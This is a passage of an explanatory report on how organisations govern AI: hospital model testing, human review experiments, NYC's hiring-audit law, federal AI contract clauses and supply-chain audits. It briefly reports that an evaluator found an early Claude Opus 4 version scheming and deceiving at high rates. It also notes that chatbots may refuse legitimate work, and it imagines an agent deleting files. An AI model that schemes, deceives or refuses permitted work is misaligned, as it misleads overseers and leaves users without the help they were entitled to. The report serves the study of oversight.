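The share of hospitals that test any of their models hardly changed, but more hospitals now test most of them. That increase is progress if the answers are accurate, but hospitals reported on themselves, and the survey had no standard for what counts as an evaluation. The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Yet in 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether the hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had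 tested them for bias. If the best-informed person doesn't know, the results probably didn't influence any decision.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 47% of hospitals using predictive models applied all three checks to most or all of their models, while 33% applied none of the checks that widely.

Hospitals that used predictive AI to identify inpatient risks were also more likely to report local testing than those that used it to automate billing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Yet billing was the fastest-growing use, rising in a year from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI, while scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Nong and colleagues suspect that hospitals wrongly see billing and scheduling tools as low-risk.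 In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong gave the example of a clinic that double-books patients whom a model flags as likely to miss their appointments. If those patients turn up, they may get only five minutes with the doctor.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that an insurer used to find very sick patients who needed extra support. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less, and they had to be much sicker than white patients to get the same help. The algorithm might have passed a test of how well it predicted cost. To find the fault, someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and a non-technical executive can ask that as well as an engineer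 can.

### A named person able to refuse

A bad test result changes nothing unless someone acts on it. Suppose ten of a hospital's AI tools have a serious fault. The hospital's register lists eight of them, staff test six of those, and the tests reveal the fault in four. If one executive has to approve every tool and refuses those four, six faulty tools remain in use. If a committee can only advise against the four, and department heads follow its advice half the time, eight remain. If nobody has to act on the results and nobody does, all ten remain, even though the hospital paid for the tests.

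In 2024, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special committee for predictive AI (66%) and department heads (60%), while 55% named a senior executive. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the firm's quantitative models. But each group in a bank has a different task, whereas four hospital groups with the same task could each leave it to the others. The survey did not ask who could refuse a tool.

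Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres found decision processes ranging from a standing committee that reviewed every tool that used machine learning to a single person who decided what to use. Interviewees at only four of the centres described any consideration of equity. Nong prefers the committee because it is consistent and transparent. A committee also continues when any one member leaves. But a committee that can only advise may stop fewer bad tools than one person with a veto, like the city IT director who turned down a vendor for withholding basic performance information. A firm can combine the two by having a committee review each tool and a named executive sign the approval.

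Someone also needs the power to switch a tool off once it is in use. The AAA-ICDR Institute's *The AI Governance Gap* reports a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. Only 33% had a clear process for escalating problems with an AI system, and 42% dealt with incidents informally, case by case. If an agent is deleting files at a firm without a set process, staff may have to find out who is allowed to stop it before anyone can act.

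### Human review

Many firms rely on a person to check what AI produces. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether the name a firm gives its AI affects how well people check its output. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Some companies also give an agent a job title and performance reviews.

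About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers checked budgets, and HR managers checked job descriptions. Randomly assigned groups reviewed identical documents but were told different things about who wrote them. One group read that an AI tool had produced the drafts, another that they were the work of "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that they were the work of Alex, a human employee.

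The label had no significant effect on any main outcome across the whole sample, but it did affect managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts.

| Outcome among managers at firms with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | Down 0.07 (16%) |
| Asked for an extra review that could cost them money | 50% | Up 22 points (44%) |
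| Share of responsibility they took themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | Up 8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. Managers checked a human employee's work at least as carefully as an AI tool's, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the drop. Wiles and colleagues suggest that these managers had come to see an AI employee as responsible for its own work. But a firm can't discipline or dismiss an AI agent in any way that matters to the agent, so no one takes on the responsibility that managers give up.

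The result should be replicated before firms rely on it. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms with AI agents on their charts, that subgroup had only about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. An effect that appears in one subgroup but not in the whole sample is also more likely to be chance, and the shifts in responsibility were only weakly significant. The researchers randomised the labels, but companies had chosen whether to put agents on their charts, so the experiment can't show that listing an agent makes managers careless. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

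Some of the extra requests for review were justified. Managers earned money for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost money if they had caught most of them. With the "AI employee" label, managers at firms with agents on their org charts made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often. They checked less carefully, but many seem to have known it. When a second review cost them nothing, though, almost all managers requested one, whatever the label. A firm that makes escalation free may therefore just pass all the review work to the next person.

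Human review was weak even under the "AI tool" label. At firms without agents on their charts, managers who thought a tool had written the drafts caught only 42% of the errors on average. They had little time and nothing at stake beyond the experiment, so they may do better at work. Still, a firm that counts on human review should measure how many errors its reviewers catch by putting known errors into a sample of documents, as Wiles and colleagues did.

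### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passes its first test can get worse later. Suppose a hospital finds in January that its sepsis model catches 80 of every 100 cases. In June the laboratory changes how it records a blood test, and the model then catches only 55. The hospital will notice only if someone repeats the count, and it will act sooner if it has already decided to switch the model off when it catches fewer than, say, 70.

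Firms seem to pay less attention to a tool once it is running. In the AAA-ICDR Institute survey, 72% of organisations applied their governance during development and testing, but only 44% applied it when monitoring tools after launch, and 28% had a systematic way to learn from incidents. Hospitals report doing better, with 58% monitoring most or all of their predictive models.

Monitoring is difficult partly because it requires knowing what happened. A loan officer can compare a refusal letter with the applicant's file, but the sepsis model's results are harder to judge. If it raises an alarm and doctors treat the patient in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm. Someone has to review individual cases to tell correct warnings from false alarms.

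This kind of review became routine at the European telecommunications company that Thuis and Levina studied. Staff often bypassed the official AI platform and used simpler, unofficial tools for governance. The company set and enforced its rules largely through frequent model review meetings, along with community workshops and standards that teams used to regulate themselves.

An auditor who looked only at use of the platform would have concluded that staff were ignoring governance, when some of them were doing it elsewhere. Thuis and Levina argue that discussion spread shared values about AI and helped overcome the limits of bureaucratic controls. In a meeting, unlike on a form, colleagues can ask follow-up questions when an answer is vague.

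But meetings depend on the people who attend them, so a reorganisation can end them without anyone deciding to drop the safeguard. Unofficial tools may also leave no record for an auditor to check. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the meetings made the company's models safer. A firm copying the practice could hold the same meetings and add a short record of each decision, including who can stop the model and when the group will look at it again.

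### Outside enforcement

Firms may be more likely to keep up these checks if someone outside the firm can punish them for stopping. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a useful test because it imposes a duty on employers but leaves them a lot of discretion. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

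The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool recommends 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. That is below the 0.8 that American regulators have used as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires an audit but does not require a good result, so the employer can publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. This is an example of means-end decoupling, because an employer could comply fully with Local Law 144 without making its hiring any fairer.

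Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website for them. Of 391 employers, 267 had open jobs in the city. Among those 267, the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) puts the total number of audits published in the law's first six months at 19.

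These low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. Some don't use automated tools, and others do but have concluded that the law doesn't cover them, which employers can decide for themselves. The law applies only when a tool plays a predominant role in the decision, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains, so an employer can avoid it by giving that role to human managers. This could encourage real human judgement. But if software ranks 500 applicants and a manager looks only at the top 20, the software has rejected 480 people even though the manager makes the final choice. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of review took place.

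The same freedom makes the published audits hard to interpret. Most of those in the *Null Compliance* study met the 0.8 standard. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply. Audits may also differ in what they cover. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, and that they largely let auditors decide what evidence to collect.

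Enforcement was weak as well. The state comptroller judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 potential ones. Even if only half of those were violations, the city missed most of them.

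Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using such tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. Applicants lose little when an employer drops a biased algorithm, but a tired recruiter skimming 500 CVs may also be biased and doesn't have to be audited.

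The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also has a larger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and algorithmic decision-making has been an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, so the threat of enforcement may at least produce better registers. More inspectors could catch employers who skip a required audit, but they will find it harder to challenge an employer who claims that a human made the decision, unless the city requires employers to record and justify that claim.

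Outside pressure may also explain part of the difference between clinical and administrative tools in hospitals. Nong points out that the Food and Drug Administration has rules for clinical tools and that hospitals fear malpractice claims, while billing and scheduling tools get little comparable oversight. This is consistent with hospitals testing billing tools less often, but hospitals may also have more staff who know how to test a clinical model.

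In a 2025 survey of 1,221 respondents by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, 87% said that internal bodies primarily held their organisation accountable for its use of AI, while 7.5% named regulators. Regulation may still influence those internal bodies, since a board may demand an audit because it expects a regulator to ask for one.

### Money and skill

Organisations that check their AI thoroughly may also perform better for other reasons. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high margins, belonged to a hospital system or built models themselves. They attribute the last result to skill, since building and testing a model require similar expertise. Chang and colleagues' figures show that recent progress was uneven. The table gives the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

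| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Independent hospitals and those that used smaller vendors made almost no progress. The improvement may therefore have come more from a few large systems and one vendor than from thousands of separate decisions. If a system of 50 hospitals sets up a central testing team, all 50 can report that they test their models. This is good for their patients, but an independent hospital can't get the same result just by adopting the same policy.

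Everson and colleagues compared hospitals already using generative AI in 2024 with those planning to start within a year. Hospitals that applied all three checks to most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI than hospitals that applied one, after accounting for size, ownership, vendor and finances. Hospitals that applied none of the checks were also less likely to be early users than those that applied one, so a slow start can reflect a lack of capacity or caution, perhaps while waiting for better evidence. Everson and colleagues warn that their results don't establish causes.

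If caution did delay adoption, the delay was short. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The paper describes this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure of 32% covered only AI built into the hospital's records system. On that narrower measure, use almost doubled, to 61%. The study did not measure whether testing kept up with adoption.

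Consultants make stronger claims about the benefits of governance, based on their surveys. BCG reports that leaders in responsible AI are twice as likely as other companies to gain business benefits from their efforts. This result, like PwC's correlation between responsible AI and financial performance, may only reflect how well the companies are run. People who have built an extensive programme also have a motive to believe it is worthwhile.

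BCG found that the share of respondents implementing a responsible AI programme rose from 52% in 2022 to 85% in 2025, but the share with a fully mature one rose only from 16% to 25%. The AAA-ICDR Institute similarly found that 87% of organisations had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22% said that these worked effectively in practice.

The institute concludes that the gap is not a problem of resources. Only 6% of its respondents thought adequate resources were what most separated effective from ineffective governance, while 68% cited collaboration between legal, technical and business teams. Only 11% described their own legal and technical teams as highly collaborative. The first two figures are opinions about causes, and all the respondents work at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue. Most of those organisations can afford a lawyer and an engineer, so they may well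 differ mainly in whether the two talk to each other. A small rural hospital may have nobody who can test a model, however well its staff collaborate.

The most advanced organisations the institute studied also had the most complete controls. Among those that used AI extensively, 63% had a clear escalation process, compared with 3% of those that used it little. Firms may learn to build controls as they gain experience with AI, or good controls may give them the confidence to use more of it. Firms with more money may also do more of both. A firm with only two pilot projects may not have needed an escalation process because it had no incidents to escalate.

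Nong proposes helping hospitals with fewer resources to test their AI. The regional centres that helped them adopt electronic records are a model for this. Such a programme could also show whether testing itself changes decisions. If the centres reached some hospitals a year before others, researchers could compare how often each group repaired or dropped a tool during that year, with much less risk of mistaking the effects of money for those of testing.

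## How safety demands pass to suppliers and AI developers

A hospital or bank that can't test a model itself can ask its suppliers to test it. But suppliers often build on another company's model, so a demand may have to pass through several contracts before it reaches the developer. Most large firms already vet and monitor their suppliers, which compliance staff call third-party risk management. Firms designed this process to catch problems such as bribery and weak data security, and many are still adapting it to AI.

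### From a supplier code to a refusal to buy

Firms have six main ways to make demands of a supplier. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | What the supplier has to do | What the supplier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier code of conduct | Accept general principles | Little, unless a contract makes the code binding |
| Questionnaire | Answer questions before the sale | The sale, if someone acts on the answers |
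| Certificate | Pass an outside examination | The certificate, and sales that depend on it |
| Contract clause | Keep a specific promise | Damages or termination |
| Audit right | Let the buyer check the promise | Discovery of a breach |
| Refusal to buy | Meet the buyer's condition | All of the buyer's business |

The ranking is rough, because even an audit right has no effect if nobody uses it, and an unanswered question was enough to stop one city's purchase.

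Ethisphere, which assesses companies' ethics and compliance programmes, found that only 15% of programmes had AI provisions in their code of conduct for third parties by 2025. Some of the others may have covered AI in individual contracts instead. But a paragraph in a code is easy to add, so many compliance departments without one had probably not yet thought about their suppliers' AI.

Ethisphere argues that such a paragraph gives purchasing staff and lawyers a clear basis for requesting test results later. It also recommends that firms not deploy a vendor's AI without a questionnaire, contract clauses "or" assurance evidence. The surrounding advice shows that it means all three. A firm that copies the rule should say so explicitly, because a hurried manager could think any one is enough.

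In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to collect certain information from vendors of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. This includes developer documents that summarise the model's training, known risks and benchmark scores, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). This is more than many vendors volunteered on the FactSheets that American cities use, but an agency would still need to test the finished product on its own tasks.

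Security certificates reveal little about a model's answers, so PwC's *Responsible AI and third-party risk management* suggests adding a section on AI to SOC 2 reports, which is the kind of work PwC sells.

A buyer may not know which suppliers use AI. PwC describes tools that search internet traffic for signs of AI use, such as links to ".ai" addresses. These tools could easily miss a payroll company that runs a model on its own servers, so the buyer also needs a contract that requires suppliers to disclose their use of AI.

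Buyers can use contract clauses to turn a vendor's answers into promises. TermScout's data suggest that vendors' standard terms seldom do this. A clause binds only the company that signs it, so a buyer that wants to bind the vendor's suppliers too needs a flow-down clause, which requires a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers.

### The federal clause on language models

The most detailed public example of a flow-down clause for AI comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that US government agencies can use. GSA published a draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version in the autumn. The changes between versions show which demands suppliers resisted and which the government kept.

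If an agency bought a chatbot to answer employees' questions about travel rules, GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have made the contractor responsible for every other company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI. The contractor could have used only American AI with no foreign components. Letson, Fuentes and colleagues predicted in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (2026) that negotiations would be difficult because commercial AI vendors might be unwilling or unable to change their standard terms for one customer.

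In June, GSA narrowed the clause to LLMs that process government data. It replaced the ban on foreign components with a looser duty to "maximize" the use of models from American-controlled companies. It also divided the supply chain into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out the definitions.

| Role | What the company does | Its part in the travel chatbot |
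|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the underlying model | Trains the model |
| System operator | Hosts and runs the model | Runs it in a data centre |
| System integrator | Selects, configures and adapts the model for a use | Connects it to the travel rules and writes its standing instructions |
| Service provider | Delivers the finished product to government users | Sells the chatbot to the agency |

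A company that filled several roles would have to accept several clauses. The main contractor had to vet all these companies and report any known breach within 72 hours. It could show that they complied either by passing on the clauses or by collecting attestations, which are signed statements that a company has met the requirements. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that attestations depend heavily on the accuracy of what other companies report. Even with every attestation, a contractor might not know how the model behaves.

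The June version would also have required contractors to give the government 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and time to test the new one. If a contractor identified a change that weakened a model's safety guardrails, increased its bias or made its answers less accurate, it would have had seven days to report it.

An AI provider in the chain may have no contract with the government, or may not know that its product supports a federal contract (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

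### Who can answer for someone else's model?

Suppliers sent GSA more than 75 comments on its AI clause over the summer. The data company Palantir, which offers its customers other companies' models, said that making it answer for models it doesn't control rested on "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption," according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The chipmaker Nvidia was concerned instead about publishers of freely downloadable models. It argued that duties would fall on these publishers even though they never see government data and couldn't comply, which would shut their models out of government work. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also doubted that LLM service providers could comply.

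A company that resells a chatbot can't retrain the model, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, told GSA that its members can't force developers to disclose a model's intermediate steps. But a reseller can test several models, choose which to sell, add filters and stop selling one that fails. Customers expect a carmaker to check the brakes it buys from a supplier, even though it can't redesign them. It would be reasonable to hold each company responsible for what it can change and for the suppliers it picks.

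GSA conceded several points in the final version of its AI contract clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors. The clause no longer includes the four roles. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause now flows down to subcontractors that handle government data and also design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. Contractors still have 72 hours to report a material violation.

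The final version is stricter than the June draft on one point. The draft exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. This closes a gap, because AI often enters an organisation through such tools without review.

The new flow-down rule follows a principle that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had proposed: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives an agency's files can't leak them. It works less well for a model's behaviour. If the travel chatbot's vendor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the model's developer never handles the agency's data. The clause therefore doesn't seem to apply to the developer, even though the developer decided how to train the model and what to test.

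The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. It is a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. In June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether a deviation or full rulemaking would come next. GSA now plans to follow the deviation with formal rulemaking and another round of public comments, so the terms could change again.

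### Data, origin and behaviour

Most of the March draft concerns who owns the data and where the AI comes from. Its main paragraphs contain 23 provisions, which divide roughly as follows.

| Main subject | Provisions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data, ownership and security | 11 | No training on government data; deletion at the end of the contract |
| Origin and suppliers | 4 | Only American AI; notice before adding a new provider |
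| The model's behaviour | 6 | Notice of weaker guardrails; the government's right to run its own tests |
| Mixed | 2 | Documentation; channels for feedback |

Someone else might classify a few provisions differently, but those on data and origin would still outnumber those on behaviour by about two to one. This matches how executives rank AI risks, with data first. It may also reflect what lawyers know how to write, since a contract can define deletion more precisely than "safe behaviour", which has to be spelled out for each use.

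The provisions on behaviour also had weaker consequences. The contractor had to pay to remove the AI only if the government ended the contract because the model broke the "Unbiased AI Principles", which required truthful and politically neutral answers. If the model's safety guardrails were weakened, the contractor only had to give notice. The seven-day notice period began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never tested the model would have had nothing to report. The draft also let the two sides revise the notice paragraph in each order, but not the neutrality paragraph.

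One provision, which GSA kept in June, would have barred the AI from refusing a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". This would help an agency that analyses terrorist propaganda, for example, because a chatbot might otherwise decline the work. But it could also have removed a safeguard, since developers use such policies to prevent serious misuse too, and the drafts didn't distinguish those policies from ones that block legitimate work.

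The final clause drops most of the language on unbiased AI. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label almost anything ideological. The contractor's liability for removing the AI is now capped at 25% of the affected order, which would be $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

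The government can also suspend use of a model at any time, which gives the clause more force than most private contracts have. But agencies are allowed to test the model, not required to. The clause could work as a safeguard only at an agency that has test cases and someone to run them, because otherwise nobody would know when to suspend the model.

### How a demand weakens along the chain

Suppose a bank buys a loan tool from a vendor, the vendor buys the underlying AI service from an integrator, and the integrator buys the model from its developer. The bank wants the developer to report any change that weakens the model's guardrails. At each of the three links, the buyer includes the clause in its contract with probability 0.8 and checks that its supplier complies with probability 0.5. If all of these events are independent, the clause reaches the developer with probability

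0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

and someone also checks it at every link with probability

(0.8 × 0.5) × (0.8 × 0.5) × (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.064.

| The clause has reached | Probability | Probability that every buyer so far has also checked |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | 80% | 40% |
| The integrator | 64% | 16% |
| The developer | 51% | 6% |

If the bank cares only about the developer's conduct, the clause must reach the developer and the integrator must check compliance, which happens about 26% of the time. In this example, better checking helps more than better drafting. The chance that every link passes on the clause and checks it rises from 6% to 37% if the chance of a check at each link rises from 50% to 90%, but only to 11% if the chance of passing on the clause rises from 80% to 95%. A direct contract with the developer would also help, because a single link has a 40% chance of doing both.

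The probabilities are invented, and real links are unlikely to be independent. If careful companies choose careful suppliers, more chains would be checked from end to end than the 6% implies. A vendor that has never questioned its supplier probably has a supplier that has never questioned its own, so the failures would cluster in certain chains. An executive can find out which kind of chain the firm has by asking the vendor for the latest evidence it received from its own supplier.

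The content of a demand can also weaken. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) explains that the final federal clause requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the government at least 30 days to test a major new model before the old one is retired. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model when it becomes available.

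Delays in forwarding a notice also add up along a supply chain. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. If two companies in a chain each took a week to forward the notice, the final customer would have 47 days left to test a replacement. With 30 days' notice, the customer would have only 16.

Zava recommends that private buyers copy the federal structure and run their own test cases on the service their staff will use, rather than on a separate demonstration.

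### What factory audits found and fixed

Clothing brands began to impose codes of conduct on their suppliers in the 1990s, so researchers know much more about whether such demands work in factories than in AI. Nike gave the political scientist Richard Locke and his colleagues access to its records, and they analysed audits of more than 800 of its suppliers in 51 countries (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007, *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*). Despite Nike's considerable efforts, conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse.

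Audit scores could also hide large differences. *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke, Kochan and colleagues, 2007) compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had similar audit scores. Workers at one earned more and had more say in how they did their work. Two AI vendors with identical certificates could differ just as much in how well their products work.

Conditions improved more when Nike helped suppliers change how they ran their factories. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) examined a programme that taught suppliers lean manufacturing, which organises production to reduce waste and relies more on workers' skills. The study compared more than 300 factories in 11 countries before and after adoption. Violations of labour standards, such as those on pay and working hours, fell by 15 percentage points, but health and safety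 did not improve. The programme seems to have helped with the problems that lean methods directly affected.

A bank that demands accurate refusal letters from an AI vendor could offer similar help by supplying anonymised loan files with the correct reasons for each decision. A small vendor that has never seen real files may be unable to find its own errors without such examples.

How many violations an audit reports depends partly on who conducts it and who pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 factory audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when an auditor had visited the factory before. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer. The researchers could see only the violations auditors reported, not all that existed, but these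 differences are hard to explain if auditors simply write down what they find.

*Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (2020) found that suppliers improved more when their auditors were highly trained and when audits were announced in advance. Advance notice may prompt managers to fix problems. It may also give them time to hide problems, in which case some of the improvement exists only in the audit reports.

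The strongest evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Regulators rather than buyers required these audits, and factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, about half of 473 factories instead had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. The regulator could also punish factories, so honest reports alone may not have been enough to reduce pollution.

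AI vendors usually choose and pay the accountants who write their SOC 2 reports, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. A large buyer could pay for the examination instead, or a group of buyers could share the cost and change accountants every few years.

Lessons from factory inspections apply only partly to AI models. A model's faults can be harder to find than a locked fire exit, because the model may fail only on an unusual request that nobody thinks to try. A developer can also change a model overnight, so an audit can go out of date faster than a building inspection. But one good test of a model is useful to every customer that runs the same version with similar settings, whereas a clothing brand has to inspect each factory separately.

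### Bargaining with a few developers

Nike could threaten to move its orders to another factory, but a firm that buys AI often has only a few leading developers to choose from, and its own spending may matter little to any of them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers who each bring in $1m of profit a year, and a safeguard they want would cost $20m a year. If one customer threatens to leave, the developer loses less by letting it go than by adding the safeguard. It would pay for the safeguard only if at least 21 customers made the same threat and it believed them.

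Each customer also has a reason to let others threaten to switch suppliers, because switching is expensive and every customer gets the safeguard if the threat works. PwC suggests that firms settle on a small group of pre-vetted vendors. This avoids repeated assessments, but it could weaken the threat further if a firm can no longer move its work elsewhere. A firm's threat is more credible if it keeps a second model tested and ready, even if it never uses that model.

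Customers have persuaded developers to change some practices. In *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* (2023), OpenAI announced several changes after six months of collecting feedback from businesses that build on its models. It stopped training on their data unless they agreed, and limited how long it kept the data by default. It also stopped reviewing their applications before launch, explaining that better automated monitoring had made this possible. These changes protected customers' data better but removed a check on what customers built. Monitoring may have replaced that check adequately, but customers had mainly wanted fewer obstacles.

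Copyright followed a similar pattern. In September 2023, after customers asked about the risk of copyright claims, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against such claims if they kept the product's content filters on. The customers' worry about their own liability therefore also supported a safeguard for others.

In the clearest public conflict between a buyer and a developer over safety limits, the buyer wanted fewer limits. In early 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow the use of its models for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The federal appeals court in Washington later backed the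 Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

The developer did not give way, even to a buyer of that size. Other developers may still have concluded that such limits can lose them government business. Law360 suggests the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, so outsiders may hear less about similar pressure in future.

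OpenAI's and Microsoft's customers were worried about losses to themselves, which fits how firms weigh risks. There seems to be no well-documented case in which business customers made a developer adopt a stricter safeguard against severe harm to the public. Private negotiations could have produced such safeguards without the public knowing, since neither side would normally publish the terms.

Buyers could bargain together, as clothing companies did after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Over 200 companies signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The companies agreed to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, so a factory could no longer avoid repairs by switching to another company that had signed.

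AI buyers would be in a weaker position than the clothing companies, which had thousands of competing factories to choose from. But they already have some of what they need to act together. The public bodies in the GovAI Coalition, for example, could agree not to buy from any vendor that leaves the FactSheet's question on performance blank. Private firms would need legal advice before trying this, because a joint refusal to buy can break competition law.

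### Outside audits of developers

Customers can't check some facts about a model, however strong their contracts. For example, a bank can test the released model on its loan files, but it can't examine earlier versions, see how the developer's staff use unreleased models, or check whether the developer follows its own safety rules.

An outside evaluator with access to a model before its release can find problems that customers can't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, says that the research group Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic continued to train the model and reported that the released version behaved much better. Customers couldn't have run the test themselves because they never had the early version, and they depended on Anthropic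 to publish the result.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 should produce audits sooner. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31.

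The accord is voluntary, and its minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. This may not be a problem if the auditors start work later, but a developer could pick an auditor whose methods suit it and then argue that the standards should match those methods.

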